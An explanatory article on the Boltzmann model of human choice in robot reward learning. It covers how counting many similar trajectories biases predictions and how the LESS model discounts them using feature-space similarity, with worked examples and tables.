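# Similarity-reweighted Boltzmann models of human demonstrations and corrections in robotics

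## What does a robot assume about people when it learns from their movements?

A similarity-reweighted Boltzmann model describes mathematically how a person chooses a movement. Robots use such models to infer what a person wanted from what they did. The standard one is the Boltzmann model, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. It assumes that people choose with some randomness, and that the probability of a movement rises exponentially with how good the person thinks it is. A similarity-reweighted version gives less weight to movements that have many near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed such a version for robots in *LESS is More* and named it LESS, short for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections. LESS changes only one part of the Boltzmann model.

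Robots need such a model because people struggle to write down what they want as a formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot arm that has to trade efficiency against its distance from a person. If a designer raises the weight on efficiency to get a smoother motion in one setting, the arm may pass too close to the person in another. Showing the robot what to do is often easier. A person can give a demonstration by guiding the arm through the task, or a correction by pushing the arm off its planned course while it moves.

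### The mug and the laptop

A robot arm might carry a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with nearly this task. The arm's whole movement from start to end is called a trajectory, usually written as the Greek letter ξ, and the robot represents it as a list of positions. In a simulated coffee scene that the same three researchers built for *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), each trajectory has 21 waypoints, and each waypoint records the arm's configuration and the position and rotation of every joint.

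People do not judge a movement by its joint angles. They care about things like how near the mug came to the laptop, and a feature is a number that captures one such thing for a whole trajectory. The simulated coffee scene has four features that matter to the task: horizontal distance from the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance from the person, and how upright the mug stays. A reward function turns the features into a single score, usually a weighted sum:

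R(ξ; θ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. The robot can compute the features but does not know the weights, so learning what the person wants means learning θ. Someone who worries about the laptop has a large positive weight on distance from it, and someone in a hurry has a large negative weight on path length.

A single movement seldom determines the weights, because it changes several features at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a person who drags an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could have been what the person wanted. To compare these explanations, the robot has to consider what else the person could have done, and the trajectories it considers make up the choice set.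 For example, a long detour is good evidence of caution, but only if a short path was open.

### Luce's rule and the Boltzmann model

The arithmetic for choices from a set comes from mathematical psychology. R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, and one consequence of it, which Decision Science News calls the ratio rule, is that the probability of an option equals its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths:

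P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

The sum runs over every option o′ in the set, and v is a positive number that measures how desirable an option is. If v is 3 for tea and 1 for coffee, a person picks tea three times out of four. If juice is added with a v of 1, tea drops to three times out of five and coffee to one in five, but tea is still three times as likely as coffee. The ratio stays the same when options are added, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Boltzmann model is a special case of Luce's rule, so it has the same property, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes.

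Rewards can be negative and strengths cannot, so the Boltzmann model takes the exponential of the reward as the strength:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′; θ))

The factor β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the trajectory with the highest reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at a heuristic value. Since β multiplies the reward, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight in θ. The value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the weights is fixed, for instance by requiring the weight vector to have length one.

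The denominator, called the normalizer, adds up the exponentiated rewards of every option in the choice set so that the probabilities total one. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the sum is strictly an integral over all possible trajectories, and nobody can compute that integral exactly for a seven-joint arm. In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues instead sum over a finite sample of trajectories and test a finite list of candidate weights.

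### One demonstration, worked through

Suppose the choice set holds three trajectories, which pass the laptop at different distances, and the robot considers two hypotheses about the person. Under "hurry", the weight is −5 per meter of path length and 0 on distance from the laptop. Under "careful", path length has the same weight and each meter of average distance from the laptop earns +10. With β = 1 the model gives:

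| Trajectory | Length (m) | Average distance from laptop (m) | Reward, hurry | Probability, hurry | Reward, careful | Probability, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 | 0.1 | −4 | 0.67 | −3 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.3 | −5 | 0.24 | −2 | 0.24 |
| Wide | 1.2 | 0.5 | −6 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.67 |

The robot starts undecided, with a belief b of one half in each hypothesis. Then the person demonstrates the wide trajectory. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observed movement, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

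b′(θ) = b(θ) P(ξ | θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(ξ | θ′)

For "careful", this is 0.5 × 0.67 divided by (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.09), or about 0.88. The updated probabilities over reward functions are the robot's posterior. A second wide demonstration would raise the probability of "careful" to 0.98.

The same model predicts what the person will do next, which a robot needs if it is to coordinate its own motion with theirs. For a prediction the robot averages over its belief:

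P(ξ) = Σ b(θ) P(ξ | θ)

The demonstration raises the robot's predicted probability of the wide trajectory from 0.38 to 0.60 and lowers that of the direct one from 0.38 to 0.16. The probability of the middle one stays at 0.24.

Suppose the person had demonstrated the middle trajectory instead. Its exponentiated reward is about 0.007 under "hurry" and 0.135 under "careful", so a robot that compared these raw numbers would conclude that the person is careful. But "careful" gives higher rewards to every trajectory in the set, and its normalizer is also about twenty times as large. Dividing by the normalizers gives the middle trajectory a probability of 0.24 under both hypotheses, so the robot's belief stays at one half. A demonstration is evidence for a hypothesis when the hypothesis gives it a high reward relative to the other trajectories.

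The rationality parameter β determines how far one demonstration moves the robot's belief. With β = 2, a single wide trajectory raises the probability of "careful" to 0.98. If the person was in a hurry and steered the arm badly, the robot is now almost certain of the wrong thing. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high seriously damaged the learned reward, while setting it too low did much less damage. They also proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β increases. They propose estimating β beforehand by asking people for feedback on reward functions that the robot already knows.

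No value of β helps if the right reward function is missing from the list. A person who only wants the mug to stay low over the table, so that it survives a fall, fits neither "hurry" nor "careful", but the robot's probabilities for those two will still add up to one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that tracking uncertainty does not solve this problem, because the robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct.

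### Demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set

A demonstration fits the formula directly because it is a trajectory, whereas a push on the arm is not. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original behavior once it ended. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a push contains information about how the robot should be doing the task.

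Jeon and colleagues describe demonstrations, physical corrections and several other kinds of feedback in a single framework, which they call reward-rational choice. Each kind of feedback has a choice set, which contains the person's options, and a grounding function, which translates each option into a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories) so that it can be assigned a reward. For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown, and each trajectory translates to itself. For a correction, the options are the changes the person could have made to the arm's configuration at that moment, and the grounding function translates each into the robot's planned trajectory, smoothly bent to pass through the new point. The framework also covers an off switch, which the person can press or leave alone. Pressing it translates into a trajectory in which the robot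 stays where it is for the remaining time.

Once every option has a reward, the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule apply as before. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, so a robot can use both demonstrations and pushes to update a single belief about the reward. Each kind of feedback can have its own β.

When a robot asks a person which of two trajectories is better, the choice set is known, but for demonstrations and pushes the robot has to guess it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may guess wrong and learn a worse reward as a result. It is especially unclear what belongs in the set for pushes. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume less about corrections. Working with 876 corrections from 120 people, they infer only that the person prefers the corrected motion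 to the one it replaced, not that it is the best one available. For demonstrations, LESS works with whole trajectories, while Ghosal and colleagues model a series of choices, one action at a time, because a person cannot select a whole trajectory in advance in a world with chance events.

### Why an exponential, and over which options?

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with a maximum-entropy argument. They assume that a person satisfices, meaning that the rewards of the person's choices fall short of the best available by an average of ε. Many probability distributions over the choice set have that average shortfall. The one with the highest entropy adds no further assumption about the person, and it is the Boltzmann model with β determined by ε. When ε is near zero, β is very large, and when ε equals the average shortfall of purely random choice, β is 0. In the mug example, β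 = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.42.

This makes the model a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list systematic departures from optimal choice, including framing effects and loss aversion, that do not look like random error around the best option. Attention is another difficulty, because someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may let its distance from the laptop vary while still caring about the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues therefore keep the exponential but give each feature its own rationality parameter.

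The maximum-entropy argument also takes the choice set as given. It spreads probability as evenly over the options as the average reward allows, so the result depends on how the options are counted. Luce's constant ratios do not remove that dependence. They fix the relative probability of two trajectories under one reward function, but Bayes' rule uses the probability of one trajectory under several reward functions, and each of those probabilities is divided by a normalizer that sums over every option.

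The middle trajectory shows how much the robot's inference can depend on the choice set. When the set contains all three trajectories, demonstrating the middle one leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. If the robot leaves out the direct trajectory, perhaps because it believes that the laptop's raised screen blocks that path, the middle trajectory becomes the shortest available, and the same demonstration raises the belief in "hurry" from 0.50 to 0.73. If the robot leaves out the wide trajectory instead, the belief in "careful" rises to 0.73. The person's movement and both reward functions are the same in all three cases. This choice set is small enough to check by eye, but a real arm has a continuum of possible trajectories, many of them nearly identical, and every one that the robot counts adds to the normalizer.

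## Why does the Boltzmann model favor goals that many similar paths reach?

Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the two paths are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. Bobu and colleagues then add two more paths on the right, both similar to the original right-hand path and just as good. The model now gives each of the four paths a probability of 0.25, so the predicted chance that the person goes left is halved, even though the left path is as good as before and the person's wishes haven't changed.

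Luce's rule produces this result. It keeps the left path and the original right path equally likely, as constant ratios require, and gives each added path the same probability. This is sensible if the added paths are real alternatives, but if they are the same route with a slightly different bend, the model counts one option three times.

### The size of the bonus

Let N paths lead to the same goal, each with reward R, and write Z for the normalizer. The probability of reaching the goal is the sum of the probabilities of its paths:

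P(goal) = N exp(βR) / Z = exp(β(R + ln(N)/β)) / Z

The right-hand form is the probability of a single path with reward R + ln(N)/β. Having N equal paths therefore raises the goal's probability as much as an extra reward of ln(N)/β would. The same holds for any group of paths, such as all those that pass an obstacle on one side. In the left-right example, N is 3, so at β = 1 the right side gets a bonus of 1.10. In the earlier mug example, where each meter of path lowers the reward by 5, that bonus would offset 22 centimeters of extra path.

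The bonus shrinks as β grows, and at β = 10 it is only 0.11. A person with a high β reliably picks the better option even when the rewards differ only slightly, so a small difference in reward is enough to outweigh the number of paths. But when the rewards are exactly equal, β has no effect. The left path still gets a probability of 0.25, and a robot cannot correct this by assuming that people are more rational.

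If the paths have different rewards, a group of N paths counts as one path with reward (1/β) ln Σ exp(βRᵢ). This is at least the reward of the best path and at most ln(N)/β above it. The worse a path is, the less it adds. If the two extra paths on the right each had a reward lower by 1, the probability of going left at β = 1 would be 0.37 instead of 0.25.

In some problems, the number of paths to an outcome clearly doesn't affect how good the outcome is. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds small molecules by adding fragments one at a time. In the paper's illustration, one molecule can be assembled in two different orders, and two others can each be assembled in only one. A Boltzmann distribution over assembly sequences therefore gives the first molecule twice the weight that its energy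 warrants.

### Seventy paths against one

On a grid, the number of similar paths to a goal can grow quickly. Suppose a person starts in a corner and takes a shortest path to one of two goals. Goal A is four cells to the right and four up, and goal B is eight cells to the right, so both are eight steps away. A shortest path to A can take its four steps right and four steps up in any order, which gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 paths, while B has one. If all steps cost the same and the goals are equally attractive, all 71 paths have the same reward. The model then favors A by 70 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.986.

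To cancel this bonus at β = 1, the person would have to value B more than A by ln 70 = 4.25. If each step costs 1, the model would still slightly favor A even if B were half as far away. At β = 5 the bonus is 0.85, less than the cost of one step.

The imbalance also grows with distance. If both goals are twice as far away, A has 12,870 shortest paths and B still has one, and the bonus at β = 1 rises to 9.46. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) shows that, in general, methods that sample whole paths this way reach an end state with probability proportional to its own weight times the number of paths that lead to it. States at the end of longer sequences typically have exponentially more paths.

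Counting only shortest paths keeps the normalizer finite. On a large open grid, each additional step multiplies the number of walks by almost four, while a step cost of 1 at β = 1 divides the weight of a walk by only 2.7. The total weight of all walks of a given length therefore grows with that length, and the normalizer becomes infinite. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can happen even when every state has a negative reward. When they modeled Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes, they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which saved computation and limited the number of loops.

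### From a count to a volume

A robot arm has a continuum of trajectories, so N has no direct meaning. The Boltzmann model instead assigns a probability density to trajectories. The probability of a group of trajectories is the integral of exp(βR) over the group, divided by the integral over all trajectories. If every trajectory in two groups has the same reward, the groups' probabilities are proportional to their volumes V₁ and V₂. If V₁ is larger, the model favors the first group as if its reward were higher by ln(V₁/V₂)/β.

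In a space with many dimensions, modest differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. For example, the arm might be able to carry the mug through a gap 10 centimeters wide or along an open route 20 centimeters wide. If the robot describes this part of the movement by ten waypoints, each of which can lie anywhere across the route, the open route has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume of the gap and a bonus of 6.9 at β = 1. Describing the same movement by twenty waypoints raises the bonus to 13.9. A penalty on jerky motion would tie neighboring waypoints together and reduce these figures. The volume also depends on whether the robot describes a trajectory by its joint angles or by the positions of its hand.

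Bobu and colleagues point out that trajectories have few neighbors near joint limits and between two nearby obstacles. A joint at its limit can turn in only one direction, which removes about half of the possible variations. If three joints are at their limits, about an eighth remain. Between two obstacles, a small shift to either side causes a collision. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts such movements too rarely, even when a person has good reason to make them.

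A wide range of equally good actions can even outweigh a higher reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains a robot to collect reward while keeping its actions varied. The robot first moves to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the range of actions earns a reward of 1 and the rest earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best action in the good state therefore earns 2 more than any action in the bad state, but the bad state's range of equally good actions is ten times as wide. At β = 1, that extra width is worth ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which is more than the difference in reward, so the method favors the bad state.

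When Zhang and colleagues trained a robot with soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, its average action settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. When they used proximal policy optimization, which is not a maximum-entropy algorithm, the robot learned to go to the good state. The experiment did not study people, but the same integral appears in a Boltzmann prediction of a person's movement.

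### The same bonus in the soft value function

Robots do not have to list trajectories to use the Boltzmann model. Ziebart and colleagues built it into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behavior, with an algorithm that works backward from the end of the task. The method computes a soft value for every state. An ordinary value function gives the highest total reward obtainable from a state onward, and so takes the maximum over the available actions. The soft version replaces that maximum with a log-sum-exp. With β written in, the recursion in Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a world without chance events or discounting, is:

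V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the sum is over actions. If m actions have the same Q, the soft value is Q + ln(m)/β, where ln(m)/β is the same path bonus, added at a single step.

Over a whole movement, these additions produce the full count of paths. In the grid with A as the only goal, there are two shortest paths to A from the cell one down and one left of it. From the cells two, three and four places back along the diagonal, there are 6, 20 and 70. The recursion adds up the paths from neighboring cells, as in Pascal's triangle. With a step cost of 1, the soft value at the start is −8 + ln(70)/β, while the ordinary value is −8. Gleave and Toyer prove that in a deterministic world the normalizer equals the exponential of the soft value at the start, so the recursion and the sum over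 trajectories compute the same quantity.

The bonus can also be read as a reward for variety. Gleave and Toyer describe the modeled person as maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus for randomizing, and the entropy of an even spread over 70 paths is ln 70. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that recursive logit, a standard model of how travelers choose routes, uses the same recursion under its usual assumptions. Recursive logit therefore gives the same weight to the number of paths.

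Ziebart and colleagues consider it an advantage that their model gives equally good paths equal probability. They compare it with a model that applies the Boltzmann formula separately to each action. In their example, three equally good paths connect two places. Paths 1 and 2 begin with the same action and divide later, while path 3 branches off at the start. The action-by-action model gives path 3 a probability of 0.50 and the other two 0.25 each, whereas their model gives each path one third. They object that the action-by-action probabilities depend on where the paths fork, so the probabilities change when the trip is reversed.

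That objection is sound, but if paths 1 and 2 are nearly identical, a person choosing between two routes would also be expected to take path 3 with probability 0.50. The action-by-action model in effect groups paths by their first step, which is a poor measure of similarity. On 7,403 held-out taxi trips, the most likely path under the maximum-entropy model matched at least 90% of the driver's route in 53.0% of cases, against 50.4% for the action-by-action model. This is modest evidence for comparing whole paths. The test did not isolate the effect of near-copies, and both models were given each trip's destination.

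### Starting with the goal

Knowing the destination removes one form of the bonus. A robot can first assign a prior probability to each goal and then apply the Boltzmann formula only to the paths that lead to that goal:

P(ξ) = P(goal) × exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(goal)

Each goal has its own normalizer, so a goal with 70 paths divides its probability among them, and having more paths doesn't raise its total. Ziebart and colleagues predict a driver's destination this way. For each candidate destination, they sum the exponentiated rewards of all paths from the driver's current position to it, divide by the same sum from the starting point, and multiply by the destination's prior probability. They tested the method with five destinations around the city and took the prior from a training set of trips.

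On the grid, this greatly changes how a robot interprets a person who walks straight to the right. The last column uses a prior of one half for each goal.

| Steps right so far | Shortest paths left to A | Probability of B, one normalizer | Probability of B, a normalizer for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 35 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
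| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

After four steps right, with no step up, the robot with a single normalizer still assigns both goals equal probability. The steps are equally strong evidence in both models, so the robots' estimates differ only because pooling all the paths amounts to starting with a prior of 70 to 1 for A. That prior could be right if people went to A that often, but here it comes from the layout of the grid.

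Deleu and colleagues reach the same result by adding a logarithmic term to each path's reward. When N equally good paths lead to an outcome, this correction can simply subtract ln(N)/β from the reward of each.

Neither method helps with the left-right example if it works only on goals, because all four paths lead to the same goal and the imbalance is between the two routes to it. A robot could also assign a prior to each route, but then someone has to decide which trajectories belong to which route.

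### When more paths do mean more arrivals

Counting paths is sometimes correct, because a person who makes random errors along the way ends up more often where more paths lead. Suppose a person on the grid tosses a coin at every corner to decide whether to go right or up. After eight steps the person is at A with probability 70/256, or 27%, and at B with probability 1/256, or 0.4%. The ratio is 70 to 1, as the Boltzmann model predicts.

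Errors also make it sensible to prefer a wide route. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) illustrates this with a drunken spider that can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter, so it is best for a sober spider, but a spider that sways at random may fall off and does better to walk around. *Real-Time Stochastic Optimal Control for Multi-agent Quadrotor Systems* (2015) applies the idea to a simulated drone that can fly through a small gap or take a longer way around a building. With enough noise in the controls, the best plan was to go around. When the planner ignored the noise, the drone kept to the gap and crashed.

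Kappen's mathematics gives the Boltzmann model a strong defense. For a class of problems in which the noise acts in the same directions as the controls and effort has a quadratic cost, he shows that the lowest expected cost from a given point is

J = −λ ln ∫ exp(−S/λ)

where the integral runs over all trajectories from that point, S is the cost of a trajectory, and λ increases with the noise. This is the soft value function with the sign reversed and β = 1/λ. For an agent that plans perfectly but moves imperfectly, the bonus for a wide route is therefore a correct measure of the risk it avoids. It is also tied to the amount of noise. A steady hand means a small λ and almost no bonus, whereas the β in a robot's model of a person usually has to cover shaky movement and indecision together.

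The model also has to separate chance from the person's choices. Suppose a shortcut has a cost of 0 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, each with a probability of one half, and a safe path always has a cost of 1. Multiplying each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by the probability of its outcome gives the shortcut a probability of 0.58 at β = 1, even though its average cost is 5. Gleave and Toyer explain that this formula makes people look risk-seeking because it treats a lucky outcome as if the person had chosen it. If the person can choose only the action, and the model averages the cost over the outcomes, the shortcut's probability falls to 0.02.

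### Choosing a route and straying from it

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) observe that someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport rather than comparing every physically possible trajectory. In their model, a person makes a Boltzmann choice among options, some of which are whole skills such as driving to a familiar place. An option can have its own, higher β, so the person can be undecided about which skill to use but still carry out the chosen one reliably.

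In a model like this, the value of an option is the reward the person can expect from carrying it out. If "go right" is one option, having three equally good ways to do it adds no value, and the probability of going left stays at 0.5. If the modeler lists the three right-hand paths as separate options, the probability of going left drops back to 0.25. Cundy and Filan report that their model predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another, much better than a standard model without such options. That supports the idea that people plan in larger units, though it does not directly test the path bonus.

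Deliberate choice and noisy execution can also look different during a movement. Kappen's spider delays picking a side until it is closer to the lake, because from far away its swaying may carry it to either side anyway. A person who has decided on a route can head for it from the first step. Letting people pick from paths drawn on a screen also separates the two, because an unsteady hand cannot carry them onto a different route. Bobu and colleagues tested the left-right prediction this way.

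With a real arm, both processes are usually at work. A person decides to go around the left side of the laptop, and their hand then wavers along the way. To count the decision once and still allow for the wavering, the robot needs to identify which trajectories reflect the same decision. Arm trajectories vary continuously, without the names and clear boundaries that distinguish skills like taking a taxi, so the robot needs a measure of how similar two trajectories are.

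## How does LESS discount similar trajectories?

LESS measures similarity by features. If two trajectories keep the mug equally far from the laptop and have the same length, they count as similar even if the arm's elbow bends differently. The model divides each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by its total similarity to the choice set, so a trajectory with many near-copies loses most of its weight. Bobu and colleagues derive this division from a rule that economists developed for simpler choices, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

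### Choosing an attribute first

Economists call the flaw in the left-right example the duplicates problem and illustrate it with buses. Suppose a person takes the bus rather than the train 60% of the time and doesn't care about the color of the bus. Luce's rule gives the bus a strength of 3 and the train 2. If buses come in three colors, each color has a strength of 3, and the probability of taking the train falls from 2/5 (0.40) to 2/11 (0.18).

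Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, address it with the attribute rule. An attribute is a property that matters to the person, such as being a bus. The person first picks an attribute by Luce's rule and then picks one of the options that have it:

P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] × [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option o. The value w(x) measures how desirable an attribute is, and the denominator below it sums over every attribute in the choice set. The intensity s(x, o) is usually 1 if the option has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and the denominator below it sums over every option. With w = 3 for "bus" and w = 2 for "train", the person picks "bus" with probability 0.6 and then one of the three buses at random, so each bus has a probability of 0.2 and the train's probability stays at 0.4. If no two options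 share an attribute, the second fraction equals 1 and the rule reduces to Luce's.

Options can also overlap in part. In another example from Gul and colleagues, one large airline flies to two destinations, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one of them. A traveler likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. When the large airline competes with one small airline, the traveler chooses the large one with probability 3/4, because half the time the traveler picks the destination that only it serves, and otherwise the traveler is equally likely to choose either airline. When all three airlines compete, the probability for the large one is 1/2. No set of Luce strengths fits both probabilities, because an airline chosen with probability 3/4 against each small airline would be chosen with probability 3/5 against the two together.

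Gul and colleagues treat attributes as subjective and infer them from choices. Two buses are duplicates for a person if swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. The same buses therefore have different attributes for a rider who prefers red ones than for a rider who ignores color.

### Trajectories with identical features

A robot rarely sees enough choices to infer attributes this way, so LESS takes them from the robot's features. Each trajectory has exactly one attribute, its complete list of feature values, and the desirability of that attribute is the exponentiated reward. The attribute rule then becomes

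P(ξ) = [exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(φ))] × [1 / n(ξ)]

where n(ξ) is the number of trajectories in the choice set that have the same features as ξ, and the sum runs over the distinct feature vectors φ. Bobu and colleagues write their formulas without β, which sets it to 1.

Trajectories with identical features have identical rewards, so the model treats them as one option and splits that option's probability equally among them. On the grid with 70 shortest paths to goal A and one to goal B, each goal gets a probability of 0.5 if the features record which goal a path reaches. Each path to A then has a probability of 1/140.

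Dividing every Boltzmann weight by n(ξ) and then normalizing over all trajectories gives the same probabilities. If 70 trajectories share a feature vector, each adds exp(βR)/70 to the normalizer, so together they add exp(βR).

This version counts overlap more strictly than the attribute rule, under which two airlines with one destination in common overlap in part. Here, two trajectories that pass the laptop at the same distance but differ in length have different feature vectors, so they don't overlap at all. This is a serious problem for a robot arm because average distance from the laptop is continuous, and two sampled trajectories will almost never have exactly the same value. Every n(ξ) is then 1, and the model reduces to the Boltzmann model.

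### From identical to similar

To fix this, Bobu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a similarity s(ξ, ξ′) that can take intermediate values. It has to be symmetric, it cannot be negative, and it has to be largest when a trajectory is compared with itself. The count n(ξ) becomes a sum of similarities or, over a continuum of trajectories, an integral:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

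This is the LESS model. In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues use a Gaussian similarity kernel:

s(ξ, ξ′) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

The double bars denote the straight-line distance between two feature vectors. In the mug example, the direct and middle trajectories differ by 0.2 m both in length and in average distance from the laptop, so they are 0.28 apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The kernel falls to 61% of its peak at a distance of one bandwidth, 14% at two, and 1% at three. The direct and middle trajectories therefore count as almost unrelated when σ = 0.1 and nearly the same when σ = 1.

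The factor in front of the exponential is the same for every pair of trajectories, so it cancels when the robot normalizes. Without it, the kernel peaks at 1, and the sum of similarities works as a soft count. A trajectory with no neighbors has a soft count of 1, and one with two near-perfect copies has a count of almost 3.

*Kernel Density Estimation* describes a standard way to estimate how densely data fill a space, which is to place a kernel at every data point and add the kernels up. The denominator of LESS does this, so it estimates feature density. The kernel need not be Gaussian, and the University of Helsinki's *Density estimation and cross validation* advises that its shape usually matters little. However, a Gaussian never reaches zero, so every pair of trajectories adds to the sum. A kernel that is zero beyond a fixed distance would let the robot skip most pairs.

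### The calculation on a finite sample

In practice, the robot follows five steps:

1. Sample a finite set of trajectories from the start to the goal.
2. Compute the features of each one.
3. For each trajectory, add up its similarity to every trajectory in the sample, itself included. Call the total D(ξ).
4. Divide each exponentiated reward by D(ξ).
5. Divide the results by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.

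The totals in step 3 depend on the features but not on the reward weights θ, so the robot can compute them once and repeat only steps 4 and 5 for each candidate θ. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, and 1,000 trajectories require about half a million.

Suppose four trajectories have equal rewards, and a single feature measures how far to the right of an obstacle each one passes. One passes on the left, at −1, and three pass on the right, at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The Boltzmann model gives each trajectory a probability of 0.25.

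With σ = 0.5, the path at 1.0 has a similarity of 0.98 to each of its two neighbors and 0.0003 to the left path, so its soft count is 2.96. The other two right-hand paths have soft counts of 2.90, and the left path has 1.00. Dividing 1 by each soft count gives weights of 1.00 for the left path and about 0.34 for each path on the right. After normalization, the probability of going left is 0.49, close to the 0.50 that each of two equally good routes should have.

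The answer depends heavily on the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth σ | Soft count, left path | Soft count, path at 1.0 | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.96 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.13 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 3.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.94 | 3.98 | 0.25 |

At σ = 0.02, each path is similar only to itself, so every soft count is 1 and the weights don't change. At σ = 10, all the paths are similar to each other, so every soft count is close to 4, and dividing by it has almost no effect once the robot normalizes the weights. On a finite sample without exact duplicates, LESS therefore reduces to the Boltzmann model at both extremes. For LESS to work as intended, the bandwidth σ has to be wider than the gaps within a group of similar trajectories and narrower than the gaps between groups.

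Rewards matter as much in LESS as in the Boltzmann model. If the left path's reward is 1 lower than each right path's, LESS at σ = 0.5 and β = 1 gives the left path a probability of 0.26. The Boltzmann model gives it 0.27 when there is only one right path to choose from, and 0.11 when all four paths are included.

LESS, the soft version of the attribute rule, handles duplicates less exactly. Under the attribute rule, duplicating a right-hand path leaves the probability of going left unchanged. Under LESS with σ = 0.1, adding an exact copy of the path at 1.0 raises that probability from 0.38 to 0.40. The copy shares its original's weight, but it also lowers the weight of the paths at 0.9 and 1.1, which are close enough to be partial neighbors. At σ = 0.5 the change is only about 0.001, so the effect matters mainly when the bandwidth is about as wide as the gaps within a group.

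### What the division does to a prediction

Let g(φ) be the density of trajectories around the feature values φ. The Boltzmann model's prediction for the features of the person's movement is

p(φ) ∝ g(φ) exp(βR(φ))

LESS divides by an estimate of g, and if the estimate is good, the two nearly cancel:

p(φ) ∝ [g(φ) / ĝ(φ)] × exp(βR(φ)) ≈ exp(βR(φ))

How often LESS predicts a feature value then depends on the value's reward and on whether any trajectory can achieve it, but depends little on how many trajectories do. If ten times as many trajectories pass 30 centimeters from the laptop as pass 10 centimeters from it, and all have the same reward, LESS still predicts both distances about equally often. When Bobu and colleagues reweighted the trajectories in a simulation with one feature, the feature density was approximately uniform.

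The division can also be written as a change to the reward:

exp(βR(ξ)) / D(ξ) = exp(β(R(ξ) − ln(D(ξ))/β))

The subtracted term has the same form as the path bonus ln(N)/β, with the soft count in place of the number of paths. In the example of the narrow gap and the open route, LESS subtracts approximately the open route's bonus if the two routes lie several bandwidths apart in feature space. A robot's prediction of features therefore no longer depends much on how many waypoints the robot uses or whether it describes a movement by joint angles or hand positions.

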